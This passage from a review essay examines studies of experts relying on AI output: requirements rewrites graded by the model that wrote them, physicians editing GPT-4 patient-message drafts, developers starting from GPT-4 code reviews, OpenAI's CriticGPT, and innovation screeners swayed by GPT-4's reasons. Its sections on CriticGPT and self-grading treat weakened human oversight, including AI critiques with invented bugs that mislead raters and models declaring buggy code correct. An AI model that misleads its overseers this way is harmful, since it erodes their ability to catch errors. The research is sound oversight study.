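| Unambiguous | 8 | 100% | 45 | 100% |
| Verifiable | 8 | 100% | 61 | 90% |

The engineers approved of most rewrites, even where they had seen nothing wrong with the original. They had found no DigitalHome requirement incorrect, yet they rated all of Llama 2's rewrites for correctness as improvements. They also approved of 90% of its rewrites of the stopwatch requirements for singularity, although they had at first disagreed with most of the criticisms that led to those rewrites.

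Lubos and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewrites are useful even when the flaw is minor. That is a fair reading for wording, since an acceptable sentence can usually be made a bit clearer. It is less convincing for correctness, because the engineers could judge what the client needed only from a project description. The stopwatch app had no client, so nobody could have confirmed whether a rewrite specified the right thing.

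The four low figures in DigitalHome deserve different amounts of weight. Those for "feasible" and "necessary" rest on 7 and 15 flagged requirements, and Lubos and colleagues say they need more examples. Those for "appropriate" and "singular" rest on over 50 each. The score for "appropriate" may be low because a model makes a requirement more specific by adding detail, and that characteristic forbids too much detail about the implementation. It is unclear exactly what the percentages count. Neither half of 7 nor half of 15 is a whole number, so the figures must count individual engineers' ratings, or only some of the rewrites.

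The model also dealt with one characteristic at a time. It flagged the requirement about lag and errors on six of the nine, which would mean six rewrites, each meant to fix one fault. An engineer can approve of all six without knowing whether one sentence could combine the fixes.

Roßkothen and colleagues collected ratings of human rewrites to compare with those of AI rewrites. They used language models to rewrite requirements in MASTeR, a set of sentence patterns such as "the system shall provide a user with the ability to...". Five requirements specialists at Vector Informatik, the automotive software company that helped develop the tool, saw each original requirement with four rewrites by models and one by people. The specialists didn't know that a human version was included. They completed 103 of these comparisons, covering 90 requirements.

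| | Accept as it is | Fix in a few seconds | Useful as a draft | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 53 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 | 49 | 21 | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen3, with automatic checks | 57 | 11 | 19 | 16 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 40 | 24 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5, with automatic checks | 41 | 20 | 19 | 23 |

The specialists would have accepted 68% of Qwen3's rewrites as they were or after a few seconds' work, compared with 69% of the human versions, so the model did about as well as people. Those people were students and researchers, which may have made them easier to match. The human versions were clearly better when they split a requirement into two, though that result comes from only 20 comparisons.

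Asking specialists whether they would accept a rewrite is better than asking whether it is an improvement, because reviewers have to make the same decision at work. But nobody checked afterwards whether the accepted versions kept the original meaning, so some of the 57 that the specialists accepted from the second Qwen3 setup may have changed the requirement. The human versions also got worse ratings when the original was long, and Roßkothen and colleagues suggest that correct rewrites of long requirements may be hard to verify. The specialists gave no reasons for their ratings, and too few of them rated the same items to show whether they agreed.

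The tool has a guard against the 100-millisecond problem. It checks its own rewrites for faults and tries again, but it doesn't pass the rewriting model any criticism that a requirement needs a specific value, because the model might invent one. The requirement then stays vague, which is the right result as long as somebody tells the reviewer that a value is missing.

### When one model writes and grades the revision

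Having a model grade its own rewrite saves reviewers time, but the grade isn't independent of the rewrite, so a high grade is weak evidence that the rewrite is right. Suppose the model that proposed the 100-millisecond limit grades its own sentence. It checks for a measurable limit and finds the one it added. If it treated 100 milliseconds as a sensible figure when writing, it will probably do the same when grading, and there is no particular reason to expect it to flag the clause about errors that it left out.

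*LLM-Assisted INVEST Evaluation and Improvement of User Stories* (Hernández-Agüero, Quesada-López and Chaves-Sánchez, 2026) tested a procedure like this on 49 user stories from a university's system for managing scholarships. GPT-5.1 scored each story from 1 to 5 on the six criteria that DeepQuali used, rewrote it, and scored the new version with the same instructions. Three requirements engineers, each with over 15 years of experience, also scored both versions.

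The experts rated GPT-5.1's rewrites higher than the model itself did. Their median rating rose from 4 to 5 for both "small" and "testable" and from 4.5 to 5 for "estimable", and after the rewrite it was 5 on all six criteria. GPT-5.1's scores rose significantly on four criteria, but its median on each of those four was 4 both before and after.

To avoid circularity, the paper measures agreement between GPT-5.1 and the experts only on the original stories, because the model helped produce the later ones. Its abstract nevertheless states that the two align particularly well after the rewrite. This is true in the sense that most of their scores were then close together near the top of the scale, but the correlation between their rankings of the stories fell from roughly 0.53–0.65 to 0.22–0.31. When nearly every story gets a 4 or a 5, two judges can score each one within a point of each other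 and still disagree about which stories are better.

The expert ratings address one kind of circularity, but not the overlap between the scoring guide and the rewrite instructions. Under the guide, a story is testable if it has criteria in the form "Given... When... Then...", and the model was instructed to add criteria in that form. Testability scores were therefore likely to rise whoever did the scoring. Scores for "Valuable", the criterion closest to what the client wants, did not change significantly in either set of ratings, although they started high and had little room to rise.

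The experts could add knowledge of the university. Two of the three knew the scholarship system and might have noticed, say, a deadline that doesn't exist. The instructions also required the model to record any case where it couldn't write a criterion without inventing information, which would have shown the experts some of the places to check. But expert engineers had already reviewed and approved the rewrites before the second round of scoring. If the three raters were among those engineers, they were partly grading their own work. Raters who hadn't reviewed the rewrites, comparing unlabeled old and new versions side by side, would have given better evidence.

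### Physicians editing drafts to patients

Studies of medical messaging record the text the expert would have sent, which the studies of requirements mostly don't. Many patients now write to their physicians through online portals, and some hospitals use language models to draft replies, which a physician then edits and sends.

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied six radiation oncologists in a simulation. GPT-4 wrote 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients, which an oncologist edited for realism. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each message. Each physician first answered 26 of the messages unaided, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same messages until they were fit to send.

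The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The mix of content in the edited replies differed significantly from that in the physicians' own replies (*p* < 0.0001), but there was no significant difference between the edited replies and the drafts (*p* = 0.81). This doesn't show that the edited replies and drafts had the same mix, and because the test compared totals across all the replies, individual replies may have changed more than the result suggests.

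The drafts were more likely than the physicians' own replies to explain things at length and recommend self-care, and less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or not. Some of what the physicians accepted was surely an improvement, because a 34-word reply leaves a lot out. But the physicians had already decided what to tell each patient when they approved replies with different content. Chen and colleagues suggest both automation bias and anchoring as causes. They also say the physicians did not know the source of the messages. If that includes the drafts, anchoring is the better explanation, because people can't defer to a machine they don't know about.

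The physicians also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts. The average kappa for the content of their replies was 0.52, compared with 0.10 when they wrote alone. People who start from the same text will tend to agree whether or not the text is right, though a hospital might still welcome the consistency.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measured how much clinicians normally differ. They collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Let *P* be the share of the draft that the second clinician would keep, and *R* the share of her own reply that the draft already contains. The score is

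F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and it is 1 if she would change nothing. A language model trained for the purpose did the matching, sentence by sentence. One clinician's reply scored 0.24 as a draft for another on specific content, and 0.62 on broad themes such as reassurance or planning for what might go wrong. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 and 0.64.

By this measure, the model's draft resembled a clinician's own reply about as little as a colleague's would. A draft can cover the right topics and still give different advice on each. The result also makes it more likely that anchoring occurred in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Clinicians writing independently share so little specific content that the six oncologists would be unlikely to have arrived at the drafts' content on their own.

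Seegmiller and colleagues also found that drafts from three small models with no special instructions differed consistently from clinicians' replies. The models tended to explain where a clinician would first have asked a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and the models in 2%, while the models offered a medical assessment in 89% and clinicians in 34%. Instructions that described each theme raised the models' share of replies with symptom questions to 26%, but also made assessments slightly more common.

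### Leaving a draft alone

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, recorded how often doctors changed drafts written by GPT-4o. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three different doctors answered each question: one wrote from scratch, one could edit GPT-4o's draft directly, and one could tell the model how to revise its draft. Doctors who could edit directly changed 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), while those who could give instructions changed 51 (35.4%).

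One doctor said afterwards that a draft had told patients they could wash their hair after a week. He would have said two weeks, but he left it in because it was "not completely wrong". His patient would therefore have received advice under his name that he would not have given. This isn't clearly overreliance, since other surgeons might well say one week.

The timings help to explain why doctors let such things pass. Editing a draft took 50 seconds on average and writing an answer from scratch took 52, so doctors saved almost no time on the drafts they edited. They saved time on the drafts they left unedited, which took about 21 seconds each, as calculated from the published averages. That is enough time to read a short paragraph, but it leaves little time to think about what the paragraph omits. A hospital that adopts drafts to save time is relying on its doctors to leave most of them unedited.

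On average, that seems to have done no harm in this experiment. Other doctors, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than answers written from scratch. They rarely rated an answer as harmful, doing so 14 times for answers from scratch, 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts revised by instruction. The comparison somewhat favors the drafts, because the doctors' own answers averaged only 90 characters, while the edited drafts averaged 335. Even so, anyone who argues that the doctors should have intervened more must account for the worse ratings of their unaided answers.

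Doctors who use these tools with real patients seem to intervene much more. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Physicians with access to GPT-4's drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying, and sent longer replies. In the published examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a similar pattern in other live pilots, where clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

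Simulations may overstate how often physicians defer to AI drafts, because participants have to start from the draft, while physicians at work know their patients and can ignore it. On the other hand, busy physicians presumably choose to use the drafts they find convincing, and an error is more dangerous in a convincing draft.

### What planted errors reveal

The physicians in Chen and colleagues' experiment also rated how dangerous the drafts would be if sent unedited. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) they thought the draft could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or failed to convey it.

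The 11 drafts that could cause severe harm are only the ones physicians noticed. If they noticed half of such drafts, there were 22, and 11 passed as safe. The published figure would be the same if there were only 11 and physicians caught them all. The paper doesn't report how many harmful statements remained after editing.

Because the researchers know where a planted error is, they can use it to estimate *c*. They can count the physicians who removed the error, those who changed something else but left the error in, and those who sent the draft unchanged. Counting edits alone would misclassify the second group as careful reviewers. Ratings of improvement can also mislead, because a rater who misses the error will think well of the reply, and one who spots it may still prefer the reply to a 34-word answer that leaves out useful advice.

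In the cataract study, one draft falsely told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. Both doctors who received that draft caught the error. One corrected the answer, and the other told the model to delete the sentence, which removed the falsehood but may have left the patient's question unanswered. Nobody counted how many other false statements the 144 drafts contained, so we can't say whether catching this one was typical. This error was accidental, but Joshua Biro and colleagues used deliberately planted errors in a 2025 experiment with primary care physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Sharma and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that physicians over-rely on drafts.

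Researchers could run the same kind of test with requirements engineers. They would give every engineer notes from an imaginary client interview, which state that the stopwatch must respond within 10 milliseconds. Some engineers would then receive a rewrite with the correct figure, and others a rewrite that changes it to 100 milliseconds. The share who accepted the wrong figure would directly measure overreliance on the rewrite, which the ratings of improvement cannot do.

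## Professional developers who start from an AI-written code review

Before a change to a program goes live, it usually goes through code review, in which another developer reads the proposed change (called a pull request) and points out anything that needs fixing. Planted errors are easier to use in code review than in requirements work, because many of a program's faults are visible in the code.

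Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. All were working professionals except one, who had moved on to graduate school. They reviewed Java or Python versions of six small programs, including a stopwatch, a tic-tac-toe game and a number format converter. The researchers had planted 48 errors across the 12 versions. About 70% of the errors made the code harder to maintain, for example through duplicated code or a comment that no longer matched the code. The others made the program do the wrong thing. One version of the number converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers, so it would turn 255 into 377 instead of FF.

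Each developer could review up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition they had no AI review. In another, the code came with GPT-4's review as comments, which they could keep, edit or delete before adding their own. In the complete-review condition, the comments covered every planted error and nothing else. The researchers had written these comments and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that the review was automatic.

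The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition. The table gives averages per review unless marked otherwise, and the fourth row is the third row minus the second.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
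| Planted errors found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Starting from GPT-4's review made developers' final reviews longer but didn't help them find more of the planted errors. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty. The experiment gives no sign that an AI review saves developers time, but it doesn't establish that one slows them down. Even the complete review, which was entirely correct, saved no time, presumably because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

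### Where the developers looked

The 50% in the GPT-4 column is more troubling than it looks, because the supplied reviews already contained 42% of the planted errors on average. A developer who kept those findings and caught half of the remaining errors, as unaided developers did, would end up with 71%. One who kept them and finished at 50% would have found only about one in seven of the errors that GPT-4 missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but the pattern resembles that of the medical students who overlooked dangerous prescriptions when the alert system flagged something else.

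Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review drew developers' attention to the places it mentioned and away from the rest of the code. Consistent with this, each review covered about as much code as in the other conditions, but different developers commented on more of the same lines. A second reviewer would therefore add less if both started from the same AI review.

Part of that overlap is automatic, though, because two developers who keep the same supplied comment have commented on the same lines, whether or not they searched elsewhere. A count of the lines covered only by comments that developers added themselves would be better evidence.

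Another possible explanation for the result on planted errors is that GPT-4 listed only the easy ones, which the developers would have found anyway. In that case they would have reached 50% with or without its help, and their search would not have narrowed. But this could explain the whole result only if the developers would have found, without help, nearly all the errors GPT-4 listed.

People and models seem to overlap much less than that on real code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 comments in which human reviewers suggested improvements to 179 open-source pull requests, then had GPT-4 Turbo review the same files. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the people did, but matched only 45 of their comments, or 10%. The figure is 23% if it includes cases where the model flagged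 the same problem but was vague or proposed a different fix. The overlap on small programs with planted errors was probably higher, but unlikely to have been complete.

Chance is harder to rule out. According to the published regression, the GPT-4 review could have halved the odds of finding a planted error, doubled them, or had any effect in between. If half of unaided developers find an error, roughly 33% to 66% would find it with the AI review. The 71% expected if developers searched as thoroughly as they would without the review is slightly above this range, but the true range is probably wider because each developer judged several errors. Narrowing is still the best explanation of the result, but one experiment of this size can't settle the matter. Tufano and colleagues say that it may be too small and needs repeating.

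The complete-review condition suggests a limit to the effect. Each program contained four planted errors on average, and unaided developers found about half of them, so they must have reported between five and six other issues. Developers with the complete review also added between five and six issues of their own, so a short, accurate list evidently didn't stop them looking. GPT-4's list was more than twice as long and full of minor points, which may have used up more of developers' attention. It may also have contained some of the issues they would otherwise have added, so the lower count of 4.7 added issues in that condition isn't strong evidence of narrowing by itself.

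*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were requests for clarification, such as why the author was removing something. More than 95% of comments from AI reviewers proposed improvements or reported defects. If reviewers narrow their search around an AI's list, they might therefore ask fewer questions about what a change is for, and those questions can reveal that the change itself is a mistake.

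### What the developers kept

GPT-4's reviews listed 8.8 issues on average, and developers kept 7.1 of them, or 81%. Tufano and colleagues also report that developers kept 89% on average. The two figures can both be right if 89% is the average of the share kept in each review. For example, if one developer keeps 2 of 2 issues and another keeps 9 of 14, their shares average 82%, but together they kept only 69% of the issues. The gap suggests that developers cut a larger share of long lists than of short ones. The average may also depend on how the researchers counted the supplied review of the Python stopwatch, which listed no issues even though the program contained four planted errors.

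Neither figure measures overreliance. The researchers planted errors in the programs but no false comments in the AI reviews, and they didn't classify GPT-4's own comments as right or wrong. The results for the complete review show that developers almost always accept correct advice. We don't know how often they accepted wrong advice, or whether the 1.7 comments they typically deleted were wrong.

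The researchers had two other developers rate the severity of the issues from 1 (not worth holding up the change for) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted errors averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly (kappa 0.32), so the small difference between people and GPT-4 means little, but the planted errors were clearly more serious than either. GPT-4 missed the base-8 bug, yet one of its comments called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it, although the code was fairly self-explanatory. Both raters considered that comment minor.

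Keeping a trivial comment does little harm, but it makes more work for whoever wrote the code. Final reviews in the GPT-4 condition averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for unaided reviews.

Crupi and colleagues give a better idea of how many comments a reviewer ought to reject. They examined 292 of the model's comments that matched nothing a human had raised. Of the 269 they felt able to judge, 43% pointed to something meaningful, 25% did not, and 32% were generic remarks, such as asking whether the author was sure about the change. One of the meaningful comments identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of website names if they grew too long, but the second check overwrote the wrong list. One of the bad comments was that two new log messages would appear twice, when the program could only print one of them.

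If GPT-4's comments in the earlier experiment were similar in quality to those in the later study, developers who kept 81% of them must have accepted at least a few false ones. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different models, prompts and code. The judges in the later study also didn't work on the projects and declined to rate comments they would have needed inside knowledge to assess.

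Each comment also stayed in the review unless the developer deleted it. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, a suggestion counted as adopted only if someone changed the code, and developers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. This makes it hard to believe that developers accept whatever an AI tells them. But adoption rates, like the 81%, don't separate right advice from wrong. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment, so people may have ignored good suggestions along with bad ones.

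### A critic that finds more than its reviewers

The strongest evidence in favor of AI reviews comes from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and trains ChatGPT on the ratings, so training can reward bugs that the contractors miss. The researchers built CriticGPT to help the contractors notice such bugs.

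To create training material for CriticGPT, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least sometimes. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they ranked highly.

For the evaluation, contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

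- Did it catch the known bug?
- Did it leave out any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain an invented bug?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- How good was it overall?

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved.

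Some contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written, much as the developers did with GPT-4's comments. These human-AI teams reviewed code with naturally occurring bugs that another contractor had caught. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors on these teams often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

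The figures for invented bugs and nitpicks are evidence of overreliance, which the experiment with GPT-4's reviews could not provide. Contractors caught some of the bad comments but kept others, and they would have made fewer on their own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing invented problems. The published figures may understate overreliance, because the raters were also contractors and a convincing invented bug could fool them too. They had a description of the known bug to help them judge whether a critique caught it, but nothing comparable for the invented ones.

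When other contractors compared critiques for overall quality, they preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time. OpenAI describes this as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it. But the figure measures preference, not the number of bugs found, and CriticGPT's unedited critiques did at least as well, at 62.8%.

CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT answers that one contractor had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. People who rechecked supposedly flawless answers without a critique marked down only 6%. CriticGPT surely found real problems that the first contractor had missed, but the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and the people rechecking them had just read its critique.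 As with the requirements engineers who came to agree with Llama 2, the comparison can't show how often the AI corrected people's mistakes and how often it just persuaded them.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly, because that version couldn't find the bugs either. This is the paper's closest test of whether a person with an AI critique reaches the right verdict.

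The results from OpenAI and from Tufano and colleagues are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both experiments, people mostly removed items from the AI's list and found few of the errors it had missed. The final review was therefore only about as complete as the AI's, and the benefit depended on whether the AI found more errors than the person would have alone. CriticGPT found more than the contractors did, so they gained a lot. GPT-4, given a one-line request for a detailed review, found 42% of the planted errors, while the developers found 50%, so they gained nothing.

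A better model would change this result even if reviewers behaved in exactly the same way. Suppose an AI lists a share *a* of the errors, and the reviewer keeps them all and finds a share *s* of the rest. Together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

With *a* at 0.8 and *s* at one in seven, the total is about 83%. This is far better than the 50% that developers managed alone, but below the 90% they would reach if they searched for the rest as well as they do unaided. And *s* might fall further as the tool improves, since a reviewer who rarely finds anything the AI missed has less reason to keep looking.

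### Letting the AI go first

Developers seem to like having the AI's review first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar to review two of the company's pull requests each. The model o4-mini supplied a summary and a list of concerns before they began one review, while in the other the same assistant only answered questions. The researchers included the on-demand version partly because of evidence that highlighted lines can distract reviewers from the rest of the code.

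Most participants preferred the upfront review, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. They were more likely to want the on-demand assistant when they already knew the code well. These preferences mean that reviewers would rely most on the AI's list when they are least able to tell what it is missing.

One participant worried about being "a bit colored" by the suggestions and missing something else. Another imagined that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool. The researchers interviewed and observed the participants but did not count the defects they found, so we cannot tell who was right. Some participants suggested reading the code themselves before consulting the AI, which Tufano and colleagues also recommend.

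A large trial at Meta suggests that professional reviewers do check AI-suggested code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes the trial, in which GPT-4o turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes, or patches. Meta randomly chose which reviews would show the patches. Reviewers who saw them spent about 6% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for vetting the AI's code as well as their colleague's. Meta found no significant slowdown when it collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

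These reviewers weren't complacent, but checking an AI's suggestions takes time, and under a deadline that may leave less time to look for other problems. A conscientious reviewer could therefore review as narrowly as a lazy one. The trial recorded time but not missed errors, so it can't show whether this happened at Meta.

### Newer models and missing experiments

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the programs in the main experiment had between 75 and 528 lines and needed no special knowledge. Real changes often affect many files in a system that no single person fully understands. An AI might help more there, because a human reviewer is more likely to miss things, but the reviewer also has more code to skip. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo all the changed files and as many related ones as would fit, it matched only 4% of the human comments. It also approved 56% of the pull requests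 without comment, although human reviewers had found something to improve in every one, so a reviewer who took these approvals to mean the code was fine would have been wrong each time.

Current models are much better reviewers, and they can both read and run code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were often wrong. Of 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input with the output it produced or a command with its result. A developer can repeat such a demonstration in seconds, so she doesn't have to judge the complaint by how plausible it sounds. The demonstration doesn't help her find bugs that the review leaves out.

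Newer models can also distract a reviewer with the wrong complaint. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which Claude reviewed short functions that each contained one planted bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about whether the data was in order, missed the bug and declared the function correct. A developer who carefully investigated that concern would still have approved the bug.

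Neither of these tests involved human reviewers. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment with a 2026 model, in which developers review code whose defects the researchers know and only some get an AI review. Most of the controlled experiments from 2026 vary something else. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) used code with planted bugs but varied what reviewers were told about the author's seniority and use of AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements to see whether they read code differently when it was labeled as written by a language model. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among the questions that controlled studies of reviewers still need to address.

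Surveys can't show what developers overlook, because people can't report problems they didn't notice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at one company, and 89% of those asked about AI comments on their colleagues' code said they check whether the comments are valid. If their answers are accurate, this is reassuring about the risk of developers accepting false comments.

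Developers also need to read the explanation as well as the verdict. In the tests of Claude 5.5, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting. In 16 of those reviews, it described the defect but accepted the patch anyway. A developer who read the explanations would have had a chance of stopping those 16 patches.

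## Evaluators screening innovation proposals with and without AI reasons

The engineers who changed their minds about the stopwatch requirements saw Llama 2's verdicts and explanations together, so we can't tell which persuaded them. A field experiment at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program that supports social entrepreneurs, separated the effects of verdicts and explanations. MIT Solve runs yearly competitions, and its staff screen the applications before outside judges see the better ones. The 2024 competition on fairer access to health care received 531 applications.

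In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues picked 48 of these proposals at random and had 228 people screen them under three conditions: with no AI advice, with recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus GPT-4's written reasons. Each person worked under two of these conditions and screened 5 to 15 proposals in each, which gave 3,002 decisions in total.

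The experiment is useful because it includes an advice-alone condition. Both AI conditions used identical recommendations, so any difference in results between them should come from the reasons.

Seventy-two participants were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, 113 were undergraduate business students, and 43 belonged to a leadership program for students and recent graduates. Press accounts nonetheless call the participants experienced evaluators. The researchers defined expertise by connection to MIT Solve, so their experts knew the competition's standards but not necessarily medicine.

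### What the screeners saw

MIT Solve rejects a proposal if it fails any of five criteria. The proposal must be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, depend on technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Staff regard the first and last as subjective and the other three as objective.

GPT-4 judged each criterion separately. It received one example of a pass and one of a failure from the previous year's competition, wrote out its reasoning, and then estimated the probability that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. The prompt also told the model to pass only proposals that clearly qualified. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals and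 rejected 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

Two details of the screen layout affect how to interpret the comparison. People in the advice-alone condition saw a pass or fail for each criterion, so they knew which criteria the AI had marked as failed, but not why. Everyone, including people with no AI advice, could open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

### Where the reasons changed decisions

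The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. The figures for screeners without advice show how often decisions would have matched anyway. The last two rows follow from the published regressions.

| | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI passed (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI rejected, objective criteria (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
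| AI rejected, subjective criteria (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase in screeners' agreement with the AI came from its advice rather than its reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without reasons, were 19% more likely to align with them. Adding reasons raised overall agreement by only about 2 percentage points.

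The reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, where agreement rose from 44% to 56% (*p* = 0.006 in the 2024 paper). The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the published margins of error are about the size expected if every decision were independent, but the same people judged the same 17 proposals.

Screeners also adopted the AI's type of objection. When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners without AI advice rejected it on subjective criteria about 11% of the time, compared with about a third of the time with advice alone and 43% with advice and reasons.

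The reasons may have added nothing to objective rejections because the verdict alone was enough to tell screeners what to check. A screener who learns that a proposal fails the prototype criterion can look for evidence of a prototype in the application. But a verdict that a proposal doesn't deserve a reviewer's time gives her nothing specific to check, so the whole argument had to come from GPT-4's reasons. Reasons for these subjective rejections were also the hardest to verify, since no line in an application settles whether it is good enough.

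Expertise did not clearly protect evaluators from being swayed by the AI. On subjective rejections, experts were 12 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when given advice alone, and 27 points more likely when given advice with reasons, than experts without advice. For non-experts, the increases were 23 and 34 points. Experts did seem harder to persuade to pass a proposal. When the AI recommended passing one and gave reasons, non-experts became about 16 points more likely to pass it and experts only about 3.

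### Why the reasons worked for rejections

Without advice, screeners disagreed with 22% of the AI's passes and 62% of its rejections, so advice could change a much larger share of their decisions on rejections. This explains part of the contrast between passing and rejecting. Advice without reasons removed nearly half of the disagreement about passes and about a third of the disagreement about rejections. By that measure, when the AI gave no reasons, its advice to reject was no more persuasive than its advice to pass.

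The written reasons, by contrast, had no added effect on passes but a considerable one on subjective rejections. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's detailed summary of the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal is also easier to justify when an evaluator is unsure, and the AI supplies the justification.

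A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that the screening rules make it easier to persuade a screener to reject a proposal than to pass it. A proposal fails if it fails any one of the five criteria, so only one of the AI's five arguments has to convince the screener. Before she passes a proposal she doubts, she has to be satisfied on all five criteria.

The abstract of the 2025 paper attributes the extra agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria, but it doesn't define either measure. Consistency could plausibly mislead screeners, because someone who reads the same complaint under several criteria may feel that several judges have confirmed it, even though the same model read the application each time.

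The link between persuasiveness and agreement is also weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw reasons but not how persuasive those reasons were. Weak proposals are easier to argue against convincingly, and people would reject more of them anyway. Separating the effect of persuasiveness from that of proposal quality would take an experiment that varies the wording while keeping the proposal and recommendation fixed.

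### Whether the decisions improved

The researchers have given three accounts of whether AI improved the decisions. In the 2024 working paper, they compared the decisions with ratings that MIT Solve judges had given the proposals in a separate exercise. Each judge rated six proposals, and each proposal's score was the average of its judges' ratings. Good screening should pass proposals with high ratings and reject those with low ones, so a larger gap between the two is better. These are the gaps implied by the published regressions:

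| Gap in average rating between passed and rejected proposals | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
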